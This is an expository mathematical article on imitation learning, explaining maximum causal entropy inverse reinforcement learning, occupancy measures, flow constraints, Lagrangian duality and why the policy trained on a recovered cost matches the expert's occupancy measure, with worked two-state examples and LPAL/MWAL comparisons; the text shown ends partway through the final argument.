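# Imitation learning as occupancy measure matching, and why strong duality makes the induced policy match the expert

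## Learning from demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning and Lagrangian duality

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a behaviour from recorded examples of an expert performing it. It suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily specify. For example, a driver can keep a car in its lane without being able to write down a rule for doing so or a formula for scoring the result. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes several early successes, including ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University. Its neural network, with one hidden layer of five units, learned to steer a vehicle from images.

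In the setting of *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), the learner receives a fixed batch of expert trajectories, each the sequence of states and actions from one run of the task. The learner is not told what the expert was trying to achieve and cannot ask the expert about situations missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon studied an indirect way of imitating: first infer a cost that would explain the expert's behaviour, then train a policy to keep that cost low. Using Lagrangian duality, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints, they proved that in an idealised case the resulting policy visits states and takes actions exactly as often as the expert does.

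### States, actions and costs

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has finite sets of states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$. A start distribution $p_0(s)$ gives the probability that a run begins in state $s$. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

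A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action $a$ in each state $s$. A stationary policy uses the same probabilities at every time step. Imitation needs random policies because a person may act differently in the same state. For example, someone who turns left three times out of four at a junction has a policy that gives turning left a probability of 3/4 there. The expert policy $\pi_E$ is the policy that produced the demonstrations.

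A cost $c(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the agent's aim is to keep the total low. Much of the literature works with rewards instead; a reward is a negative cost. Because a run may go on for ever, a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later costs so that the sum stays finite. The expected discounted cost of a policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

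Each expectation on the right averages over the start state, the policy's actions and the transitions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 10, and a cost of 1 incurred ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that makes the expected discounted cost small, usually by trial and error in the environment or a simulator.

### Copying the actions or inferring the cost

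Behavioural cloning is the direct way to imitate an expert. It splits the trajectories into state-action pairs and applies supervised learning to them, with the state as input and the expert's action as the label. It commonly picks the policy that maximises the sum of $\log \pi(a|s)$ over the recorded pairs. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the method assumes the expert acts optimally and the data give the correct action for any state. But the method is simple, and it needs no cost function or interaction with the environment.

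When a cloned policy makes a small mistake, it ends up in a state slightly unlike those in the demonstrations. Its predictions are worse there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon give this compounding of errors as the reason cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost that explains the expert's behaviour. Because a cost ranks whole trajectories, it carries information about where an action leads as well as which action the expert took. Osa and colleagues treat the choice between the methods as a question of which one describes the behaviour more compactly. Often that is a direct map from situation to action, but for behaviour that involves planning far ahead, it can be shorter to describe the goal and let an optimiser work out the actions. In one of their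 examples, the designers of a four-legged robot recovered a cost for footsteps from demonstrations, which let the robot plan its steps on different terrain.

Inverse reinforcement learning yields only a cost function, so the learner must then run reinforcement learning on that cost to obtain a policy. The inference can itself require heavy computation, since many methods run reinforcement learning repeatedly within it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that the inference is also ill-posed, because several different rewards may induce the same optimal policy. In the extreme case, a cost of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it cannot be used to distinguish the expert's policy from any other.

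Early methods also had difficulty determining the policy. They summarised behaviour by features, measurable quantities such as distance travelled or time spent near an obstacle, and looked for a policy whose expected feature totals equalled the expert's. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, observed that usually no optimal policy achieves those totals, while many stochastic policies do. Methods therefore need a further criterion to choose among those stochastic policies.

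### Maximum causal entropy

Their answer was to choose the policy that commits itself to the least beyond what the data require. Entropy measures this lack of commitment. A choice made with probabilities $p_i$ has entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely; for an even choice between two actions it is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The causal entropy of a policy is the discounted sum of the randomness of its action choices, each given the current state:

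$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log \pi(a|s)] = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

Ziebart and colleagues defined causal entropy without discounting, for sequences of finite length. For infinite-horizon problems, *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) formulates the problem directly in terms of policies and discounts the entropy, as Ho and Ermon do.

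Entropy enters both steps of the two-step route. The training step, which Ho and Ermon write as RL, becomes

$$\mathrm{RL}(c) = \arg\min_{\pi}\; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)].$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning would put all its probability on the lowest-cost action. The entropy term penalises predictability, so the policy spreads its probability across actions while favouring those with lower costs. For a single decision between actions with costs 0 and 1, with no later steps, the minimiser makes each probability proportional to $e^{-c}$, which gives about 0.73 and 0.27.

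The same rule extends to long tasks once each action's cost includes what follows from it. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the recursion, which in terms of costs reads

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s'), \qquad V(s) = -\log\sum_a e^{-Q(s,a)}.$$

The policy is then $\pi(a|s) = e^{V(s)-Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the cost of taking an action and acting optimally from then on, net of entropy, and $V$ is a soft minimum of $Q$ over the actions. For $\gamma$ below 1, repeated substitution converges to a unique solution.

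The inference step looks for a cost with the objective

$$\max_{c}\;\Big(\min_{\pi}\; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)].$$

The bracket is the lowest expected cost, minus the entropy bonus, that any policy can reach under $c$. The last term is the expert's expected cost, which in practice the learner estimates by averaging over the demonstrations. A cost function scores well if it is low where the expert goes and high elsewhere, so that policies unlike the expert's incur a high cost. The zero cost function is no longer optimal by default. Under it, the most random policy attains the minimum in the bracket, and unless the expert is equally random, some other cost function scores higher.

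### Why the entropy counts only the agent's choices

Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories is equivalent to maximising causal entropy only in a deterministic environment. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a trajectory is the causal entropy plus a second sum that measures the randomness of the state transitions. When transitions are random, maximising the total therefore also rewards the agent for choosing actions with uncertain results.

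The bias appears even when all costs are zero, so the agent's goals don't explain it. Suppose an agent chooses once between an action with a certain outcome and a gamble that leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Causal entropy is highest when the agent picks each action half the time. Trajectory entropy also includes the randomness of the outcome, which adds $\log 2$ when the agent gambles, so it is highest when the agent gambles two-thirds of the time.

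The error can be serious, as in an example that Gleave and Toyer simplify from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a slow, certain path to a goal worth a reward of 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with reward −100. A model built on trajectory entropy treats the lucky outcome as one the agent can choose, with only a small penalty given by the logarithm of its probability. It therefore predicts that the agent will favour the shortcut when the discount factor is small enough, although the certain path always has the higher expected return.

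Ziebart and colleagues point out that an agent does not know a future state until after it has acted, so a model of its choices should not condition on that state. They also prove that, among all ways of predicting the expert's actions one at a time from what has happened so far, the maximum causal entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case log loss, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what occurs. Other entropies lack this guarantee. Causal entropy also has a computational advantage. According to *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), maximising it can be posed as a convex problem, whereas maximising the entropy of the whole process is nonconvex even in Markov decision processes.

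The training step uses no demonstrations, only a table of numbers $c(s,a)$ that the inference step chose because the expert scores well on it. Many other policies might score well on it too, so why should a policy trained on an inferred cost behave like the expert?

### Lagrangian duality in one variable

Duality deals with the same situation in a simpler form. Take a problem of the kind "minimise $f(x)$ subject to $h(x)=0$", with $x$ restricted to some domain. This is the primal problem; call its best value $p^\star$. The Lagrangian drops the constraint and puts a price on breaking it:

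$$L(x,\nu) = f(x) + \nu\,h(x).$$

The multiplier $\nu$ may be positive or negative. For each $\nu$, the dual function $g(\nu)$ is the lowest value of $L(x,\nu)$ over all $x$ in the domain, including those that violate the constraint. If $x$ satisfies the constraint, then $h(x)=0$ and $L(x,\nu)=f(x)$, so $g(\nu)$ cannot exceed $p^\star$. This property, called weak duality, holds for every problem. The dual problem is to find the $\nu$ that maximizes the lower bound $g(\nu)$.

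Strong duality holds when the best bound equals $p^\star$, which is not always the case. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, gives a sufficient condition for convex problems, called Slater's condition. When the only constraints are linear equations, this condition holds if some point in the relative interior of the domain (roughly, off its edges) satisfies them. If $p^\star$ is finite, the condition also guarantees dual attainment, meaning that some finite $\nu$ reaches the best bound. Strong duality alone does not guarantee this, since the bound might only approach $p^\star$ as $\nu$ grows without limit.

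Now minimise $x^2$ subject to $x=1$. The answer is plainly $x=1$, with value 1, but the detour through the dual is instructive. The Lagrangian is $x^2+\nu(x-1)$. For fixed $\nu$ its minimum lies at $x=-\nu/2$, and substituting this gives

$$g(\nu) = -\frac{\nu^2}{4}-\nu = 1-\left(\frac{\nu}{2}+1\right)^2.$$

The maximum of $g$ is 1, at $\nu=-2$, so strong duality holds. At that multiplier the Lagrangian is $x^2-2x+2=(x-1)^2+1$, and its only minimiser is $x=1$. Minimising the Lagrangian without the constraint therefore returns the point that satisfies it. Other multipliers can give minimisers that violate the constraint, such as $x=0$ at $\nu=0$ and $x=2$ at $\nu=-4$.

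The pair $x=1$, $\nu=-2$ is a saddle point. No other $x$ lowers the Lagrangian when $\nu=-2$, and no other $\nu$ raises it when $x=1$, because the penalty term is then zero for every $\nu$.

If we change the objective to the constant 0, with $x$ between 0 and 2, and keep the constraint $x=1$, the Lagrangian is $\nu(x-1)$. Its minimum over the interval is $-|\nu|$, so the best multiplier is $\nu=0$, which gives a bound of 0, equal to the primal value. Strong duality holds and the dual optimum exists. But at $\nu=0$ the Lagrangian is zero for every $x$, so an algorithm that minimises it may return 0.3 instead of 1. No other multiplier gives $x=1$ either, since the minimum is at $x=0$ when $\nu$ is positive and at $x=2$ when $\nu$ is negative.

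Other objectives can cause the same problem. Farina (2025), in *Lagrangian duality*, gives a linear program in two variables whose Lagrangian is also zero everywhere at the optimal multipliers. Tibshirani gives the general rule in the lecture slides *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker Conditions*. Under strong duality, every primal solution minimises the Lagrangian at a dual optimum, and if that minimiser is unique, it must be the primal solution. The minimiser is unique for $x^2$ because $x^2$ is strictly convex, which a constant objective is not.

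The objective for inferring a cost has the same form as a dual problem, with an outer maximisation over $c$ and an inner minimisation over $\pi$. The cost plays the role of the multiplier, and training a policy on it corresponds to minimising the Lagrangian with the multiplier held fixed. Gleave and Toyer derive their reward weights this way, as multipliers on the constraint that the policy's expected feature totals equal the expert's. If the analogy holds, the negative entropy must play the role of $x^2$. However, their primal problem, with the policy's action probabilities as its variables, is not convex in general, so Slater's condition does not apply to it in this form.

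## How occupancy measures turn policies into points of a convex set

Expected cost is generally not convex in a policy's action probabilities. These probabilities affect the cost both directly and through the states the agent reaches later, so over many steps they multiply one another. To avoid this problem, Ho and Ermon describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there.

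The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted number of times it visits each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

A visit at the start counts as 1, a visit one step later counts as $\gamma$, and so on. Summing $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ over actions gives the state occupancy $\rho_\pi(s)$, and for a stationary policy $\rho_\pi(s,a)=\rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)$. The agent is at exactly one state-action pair at each step, so the occupancies sum to $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Many papers multiply by $1-\gamma$ to make the total 1, but Ho and Ermon do not.

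Grouping the terms of the expected discounted cost by state-action pair, instead of by time step, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)] = \sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a).$$

For a fixed cost function, the expected cost is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, however complicated the environment.

### A two-state example

An example environment has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, which always have the intended effect. Each run starts in A, and the discount factor is 0.5. The expert switches with probability 3/4 in A and 1/4 in B.

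With these numbers, the expert moves to A with probability 1/4 from either state. The first step contributes 1 to the occupancy of A. All later steps have total weight $0.5+0.25+\dots=1$, of which a quarter goes to A and three quarters to B. The state occupancies are therefore 1.25 for A and 0.75 for B, and multiplying them by the action probabilities gives the full table.

| State and action | Expert's probability | Occupancy |
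|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| A, switch | 3/4 | 15/16 |
| B, stay | 3/4 | 9/16 |
| B, switch | 1/4 | 3/16 |

If switching costs 1 and staying costs nothing, the expert's expected cost is $15/16+3/16=9/8$.

### The flow constraints

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. In the example, an agent can spend time in B only if it has first switched out of A. In general, an agent in state $s$ either started there, with probability $p_0(s)$, or came from some earlier pair $(s',a')$. The arrival happens one step after the visit to $(s',a')$, so it carries an extra factor of $\gamma$. Adding the two contributions gives one equation for each state:

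$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = \gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\,P(s|s',a') + p_0(s), \qquad \rho(s,a)\ge 0.$$

These are the flow constraints. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, compares them to the conservation of traffic in a road network. The traffic at a junction is what starts there plus what arrives along the roads leading in. Discounting acts as if each vehicle ended its journey with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step.

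In the example, the agent reaches A by staying in A or switching from B, and reaches B by switching from A or staying in B. With $x_1,\dots,x_4$ for the occupancies in the order of the table, the equations are

$$x_1+x_2 = 1+\tfrac12(x_1+x_4), \qquad x_3+x_4=\tfrac12(x_2+x_3).$$

The expert's occupancies satisfy both: $20/16 = 1+\tfrac12\cdot 8/16$ and $12/16=\tfrac12\cdot 24/16$.

### From an occupancy measure back to a policy

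The derivation shows that the occupancy measure of any policy satisfies the flow constraints. The converse is less obvious. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, give a short proof that every table $x$ satisfying the constraints is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, namely the one obtained by normalising $x$ in each state:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

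To see why, multiply both sides by the denominator and replace it with the right-hand side of the flow constraint for $s$. This gives

$$x(s,a) = \pi(a|s)\Big[p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a')\Big].$$

The true occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$ of this policy satisfies the same system, since $\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a|s)\rho_\pi(s)$ and $\rho_\pi$ satisfies the flow constraints. So it is enough to show that the system has only one solution when $\pi$ is fixed. Syed and colleagues do this by proving that the system's matrix is strictly diagonally dominant and hence invertible.

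A more direct argument also works. Let $d$ be the difference between two solutions. The start terms cancel, leaving

$$d(s,a)=\gamma\,\pi(a|s)\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

Taking absolute values and summing over all states and actions gives $\sum|d|\le\gamma\sum|d|$, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, as do the transition probabilities from each state-action pair. Since $\gamma<1$, $d$ must be zero everywhere, so $x=\rho_\pi$.

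The normalised policy is the only one with the given occupancy measure if it visits every state. In a state it never visits, normalising means dividing zero by zero, and any action probabilities there are compatible with the same occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon cite this theorem and describe the policy as unique without that condition. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes the exception when restating the theorem from Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that two policies with equal occupancy measures visit the same states and have the same action probabilities in each of them.

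The gap is harmless for a single agent, because the agent never reaches the states in question. In a game with several players, however, a player who deviates from the demonstrated behaviour can steer play into a state that the experts never visited. Bergerault and colleagues describe a game in which learned policies match the experts' occupancy exactly, yet a player could gain by deviating, and the gain grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

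### Averaging occupancies and averaging policies

The flow constraints are linear, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, which makes the set of occupancy measures convex. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this set as the convex hull of the points of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. It also places the set in a flat space of dimension $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$.

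With two states and two actions, the set has dimension 2, since two equations constrain four numbers. The example has four deterministic policies but only three corner points. The two policies that never leave A have the same occupancies, (2, 0, 0, 0), because they differ only in what they would do in B. Moving to B and staying there gives (0, 1, 1, 0), and switching at every step gives (0, 4/3, 0, 2/3). The set is a triangle, and the expert's occupancies lie inside it, as the average of the three corners with weights 5/32, 18/32 and 9/32.

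Averaging two policies' action probabilities gives a different result from averaging their occupancies. Suppose both policies stay in B once they reach it. One always switches in A, so its state occupancies are (1, 1). The other never switches in A, so its state occupancies are (2, 0). Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that switches in A half the time, with state occupancies (4/3, 2/3). The average of the two original occupancies is (3/2, 1/2), which requires a policy that switches in A with probability 1/3.

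The probability is 1/3, not 1/2, because the policy that never switches spends more time in A. That policy contributes 1 of the 1.5 discounted visits to A in the average, and the other policy contributes 0.5.

This difference can make the expected cost nonconvex in the action probabilities. Suppose each step spent in B costs 1, and let $p$ be the probability of switching in A. The expected cost is then $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0 at $p=0$, 1 at $p=1$, and 2/3 at $p=1/2$, where a convex function could be at most 1/2. The same cost is linear in the occupancy measure. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) also contains a small deterministic environment in which the expected value is not concave in the action probabilities.

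The same change of variable helps with objectives other than cost. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) studies how an agent can spread its visits as evenly as possible over the states, as measured by the entropy of the state distribution. The paper shows with a six-state example that this entropy is not concave in the policy. Maximizing it over the set defined by the flow constraints, however, is a convex problem.

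### Mixtures and experts with memory

A weighted average of policies' occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of an agent that draws one of those policies at the start of each run, using the weights as probabilities, and follows it throughout. As Hazan and colleagues note, such a mixture need not be a stationary policy, because the agent's earlier actions give evidence of which policy it drew and so help predict its later ones. But the mixture's occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints, so by the theorem of Syed and colleagues, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure.

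The same reasoning applies to an expert whose actions depend on the past. The derivation of the flow constraints assumed that the environment's transitions depend only on the current state and action, but it holds however the agent chooses its actions. So the occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy also satisfies the constraints, and normalising it gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) extends the result to infinite state and action spaces and to problems without discounting, under a condition that limits how large the occupancies can be.

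A stationary policy can have the same occupancy measure as a non-stationary one and still behave differently. In an example with a single state, one action repeats the state and the other ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.5, a policy that repeats twice and then ends has occupancies of 1.5 for repeating and 0.25 for ending. The stationary policy with the same occupancies repeats with probability 1.5/1.75 = 6/7. The original policy always takes three actions, whereas the stationary one ends the run at its first action one time in seven.

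Two agents can have the same occupancy measure but different distributions over trajectories. In the two-state example, an agent could draw one of the three corner policies at the start of each run, with probabilities 5/32, 18/32 and 9/32. It would have the expert's occupancy measure, but it would never leave A in 5/32 of its runs, whereas the expert eventually leaves A with probability 1. If each step in A has cost 1, the expected discounted cost is 1.25 for both, but the variance is 1/8 for the mixture and 1/16 for the expert.

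Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, show that matching occupancies guarantees the expert's average performance but not its attitude to risk, which is reflected in how the total reward varies from run to run. They construct a three-step problem with a history-dependent expert whose distribution of total rewards no memoryless policy can reproduce. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, every memoryless policy's distribution differs from the expert's by at least 0.5 in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

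### Why matching occupancies is a sensible target

The learner does not know the cost function the expert was trying to minimize, but it does not need to if its occupancy measure equals the expert's. The two policies then have the same expected cost under every cost function of states and actions. Conversely, if the occupancy measures differ at some state-action pair, the policies have different expected costs under the cost function that is 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere.

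A near match is also useful. For any cost function,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c]\big| = \Big|\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)c(s,a)\Big| \le \max_{s,a}|c(s,a)|\;\sum_{s,a}\big|\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big|.$$

The last sum is the L1 distance between the occupancy measures. Bergerault and colleagues use the same bound with a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front, because they scale occupancies to sum to 1.

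In the two-state example, a learner that picks each action half the time has occupancies (3/4, 3/4, 1/4, 1/4), whose L1 distance from the expert's is 1. If no cost is larger than 1 in absolute value, the expected costs can differ by at most 1. This bound is tight, because with a cost of +1 for staying in A or switching in B and −1 for the other two pairs, the learner's expected cost is 0 and the expert's is −1. For costs between 0 and 1, the bound is half as large. Subtracting 1/2 from every cost puts them all between −1/2 and 1/2, and the gap stays the same because both occupancy measures have the same total.

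Matching only the state occupancies is not enough. A policy that switches in A with probability 0.6 and never leaves B has the same state occupancies as the expert, 1.25 in A and 0.75 in B. If switching has a cost of 1 and staying has a cost of 0, this policy's expected cost is 0.75, against the expert's 1.125. Bergerault and colleagues give a more serious case, a cooperative game with three states in which two joint policies visit every state equally often. The expert's policy earns each player an average of 2/3 per step, and the other earns −1.

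### Imitation as a linear program

Syed and colleagues proved the correspondence in order to build an algorithm on it. They worked in apprenticeship learning, where the learner tries to do at least as well as the expert under an unknown reward. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted average of $k$ known basis rewards, with unknown weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. Write $V^i(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of the $i$-th basis reward. The learner looks for the policy whose smallest advantage over the expert is as large as possible:

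$$v^\star = \max_\pi\min_i\;\big(V^i(\pi)-V^i(\pi_E)\big).$$

Copying the expert achieves 0, so $v^\star$ is never negative. Whatever the true weights are, the resulting policy's value is at least the expert's value plus $v^\star$.

An earlier algorithm by Syed and Schapire, MWAL (Multiplicative Weights Apprenticeship Learning), treats this as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then raises the weight of basis rewards on which that policy does badly compared with the expert. It returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds. It needs on the order of $\log k/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2$ rounds to come within $\varepsilon$ of the guarantee, and each round requires solving a full planning problem.

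LPAL (Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning) replaces all the rounds with one linear program. Its variables are the occupancies $x(s,a)$ and a number $B$. It maximises $B$ subject to the flow constraints and, for every $i$,

$$B\le\sum_{s,a}R^i(s,a)\,x(s,a)-V^i(\pi_E),$$

where $R^i$ is the $i$-th basis reward and the learner estimates $V^i(\pi_E)$ from the demonstrations. Normalising the solution in each state gives a stationary policy, which is easier to describe and run than a mixture.

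The program amounts to exact matching when there is one basis reward for each state-action pair, equal to 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere. Each $V^i$ is then the occupancy of a single pair. All occupancy measures have the same total, so no policy can exceed the expert on every pair. The best value of $B$ is therefore 0, and only the expert's occupancy measure achieves it.

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, restate the program with costs and derive its dual, whose variables include the weights on the basis costs. They note that solving it exactly is practical only for small problems, because the number of variables grows with the number of states.

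Syed and colleagues first compared the algorithms on square grids, where each move had a 30% chance of sending the agent to a random cell. They divided each grid into regions with one basis reward per region, and used an expert that was optimal for the true reward. They timed how long each algorithm took to reach 95% of the expert's value. With 64 regions, LPAL was about 2.5 to 7 times as fast as the faster standard version of MWAL. On the largest grid, 256 by 256 cells, LPAL took 589 seconds and that version of MWAL took 1,470.

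LPAL's speed advantage over MWAL grew with the number of basis rewards. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 regions, one for each cell, LPAL took 11 seconds and MWAL took 1,402. A variant of MWAL that solved a linear program in every round so that it could return a stationary policy, as LPAL does, took more than eight hours on the largest grid.

The second test was a driving simulator with a three-lane highway and basis rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Each of three experts was optimal for one basis reward and mediocre on the other two. For instance, the fast expert hit other cars about once a second. When the true reward was the one the expert was optimal for, both algorithms matched the expert. Syed and colleagues then drew 10,000 random sets of weights and averaged the value of each policy over them.

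| Expert | Expert's value | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both algorithms outperformed the experts, but LPAL did so by much less than MWAL, even though the two have the same theoretical guarantee. Syed and colleagues attribute this to ties: when several policies are better than the expert's, LPAL does not choose well among them. The test makes such ties likely because no policy can beat an expert on the basis reward for which that expert is optimal. So $v^\star$ is 0, and any policy that equals the expert on that reward and does no worse on the other two solves the program. The linear objective has the same value at all these solutions, so it cannot determine which is chosen, just as the constant objective in the one-variable example could not determine $x=1$.

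## Why the policy trained on the recovered cost is the primal optimum

LPAL had no good way to choose among tied policies because its objective was linear. Ho and Ermon include causal entropy in both the inference step and the training step, and the entropy breaks such ties. Their exact-matching result covers the case in which inverse reinforcement learning may return any cost function of states and actions, with no penalty on the choice. Let $\tilde c$ be a cost that inverse reinforcement learning returns for the expert, and let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy that entropy-regularised reinforcement learning returns for $\tilde c$. Then

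$$\rho_{\tilde\pi}=\rho_{\pi_E}.$$

The proof assumes that the learner knows the expert's occupancy measure exactly. It also assumes that some finite cost attains the maximum in the inference step, which is not always true.

### Causal entropy as a function of occupancy

The expected cost of a policy is a sum over state-action pairs, weighted by occupancy. Causal entropy has the same form, with $-\log\pi(a|s)$ in place of the cost:

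$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\pi(a|s).$$

The action probabilities are themselves ratios of occupancies, so the policy can drop out of the formula. With $\rho(s)=\sum_a\rho(s,a)$, define

$$\bar H(\rho) = -\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\log\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho(s)},$$

where pairs with zero occupancy contribute nothing. Then $H(\pi)=\bar H(\rho_\pi)$ for every policy, and a search over policies can become a search over occupancy measures without changing the best value.

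The formula sums the entropy of the action choice in each state, weighted by how often the policy visits that state. In the two-state example, the expert chooses between its actions with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 in both states, so the action choice in each state has entropy 0.5623. The state occupancies, 1.25 and 0.75, sum to 2, so the expert's causal entropy is $2\times 0.5623 = 1.1247$.

### Why causal entropy is strictly concave

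A function is strictly concave if its value at a weighted average of two different points is always higher than the same weighted average of its values at those points. For example, the policy that never leaves A and the policy that moves to B and stays there are both deterministic, so each has zero causal entropy. Averaging their occupancy measures equally gives the occupancy measure of a policy that moves from A to B with probability 1/3 and never leaves B. This policy makes 1.5 discounted visits to A, and the choice there has entropy 0.64, so its causal entropy is about 0.95, which is higher than the zero average of the two deterministic policies.

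Ho and Ermon prove the general case with the log-sum inequality. For non-negative $a_1,a_2$ and positive $b_1,b_2$,

$$a_1\log\frac{a_1}{b_1}+a_2\log\frac{a_2}{b_2}\;\ge\;(a_1+a_2)\log\frac{a_1+a_2}{b_1+b_2},$$

with equality only if $a_1/b_1=a_2/b_2$. Take two occupancy measures $\rho$ and $\rho'$, a weight $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, and the average $\bar\rho=\lambda\rho+(1-\lambda)\rho'$. For a state that both measures visit, set $a_1=\lambda\rho(s,a)$, $b_1=\lambda\rho(s)$, $a_2=(1-\lambda)\rho'(s,a)$ and $b_2=(1-\lambda)\rho'(s)$. The weights cancel inside the logarithms on the left, which gives

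$$\lambda\rho(s,a)\log\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho(s)}+(1-\lambda)\rho'(s,a)\log\frac{\rho'(s,a)}{\rho'(s)}\;\ge\;\bar\rho(s,a)\log\frac{\bar\rho(s,a)}{\bar\rho(s)}.$$

If only one of the measures visits a state, the two sides are equal there, because the average has the same action probabilities in that state as the measure that visits it. Summing over all pairs and reversing the signs gives $\bar H(\bar\rho)\ge\lambda\bar H(\rho)+(1-\lambda)\bar H(\rho')$, so $\bar H$ is concave.

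Equality would require $\rho$ and $\rho'$ to have the same action probabilities in every state that both visit. Ho and Ermon conclude from the correspondence between policies and occupancy measures that $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are then equal. This step needs a further argument, because an occupancy measure does not determine the policy in unvisited states. We can define a single policy that uses the action probabilities of $\rho$ in the states $\rho$ visits and those of $\rho'$ in the states that only $\rho'$ visits. Both measures satisfy the flow constraints and are consistent with this policy. A policy has only one occupancy measure, so $\rho=\rho'$, and the inequality is strict for any two different occupancy measures.

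Without the flow constraints, $\bar H$ is not strictly concave. Multiplying every entry of a table of non-negative numbers by the same positive factor leaves the ratios unchanged and multiplies $\bar H$ by that factor, so $\bar H$ is linear along any ray from the origin. Strict concavity also fails among tables with the same total. The tables (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both sum to 2, and they and their average all have $\bar H=2\log 2$. None of these three tables is an occupancy measure, because in the example a policy that chooses evenly in both states must have occupancies (3/4, 3/4, 1/4, 1/4).

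*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) extends the result from entropy to any strictly convex penalty on a policy's action probabilities. Its proof takes two arbitrary non-negative vectors, and the strict version fails at that generality, but it does hold on the set of occupancy measures. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the term hidden convexity for problems like this one, which become convex after an invertible nonlinear change of variables.

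### The matching problem and its multipliers

Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of occupancy measures and $\rho_E$ for the expert's. The primal problem is

$$\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{D}}\; -\bar H(\rho)\quad\text{such that}\quad \rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)=0\ \text{ for each pair } (s,a).$$

Since $\rho_E$ is the only point that satisfies the constraints, a learner could recover the optimal policy simply by normalising $\rho_E$ in each state. The purpose of the problem is to find its multipliers, the costs under which $\rho_E$ remains optimal even when the minimisation is over all occupancy measures.

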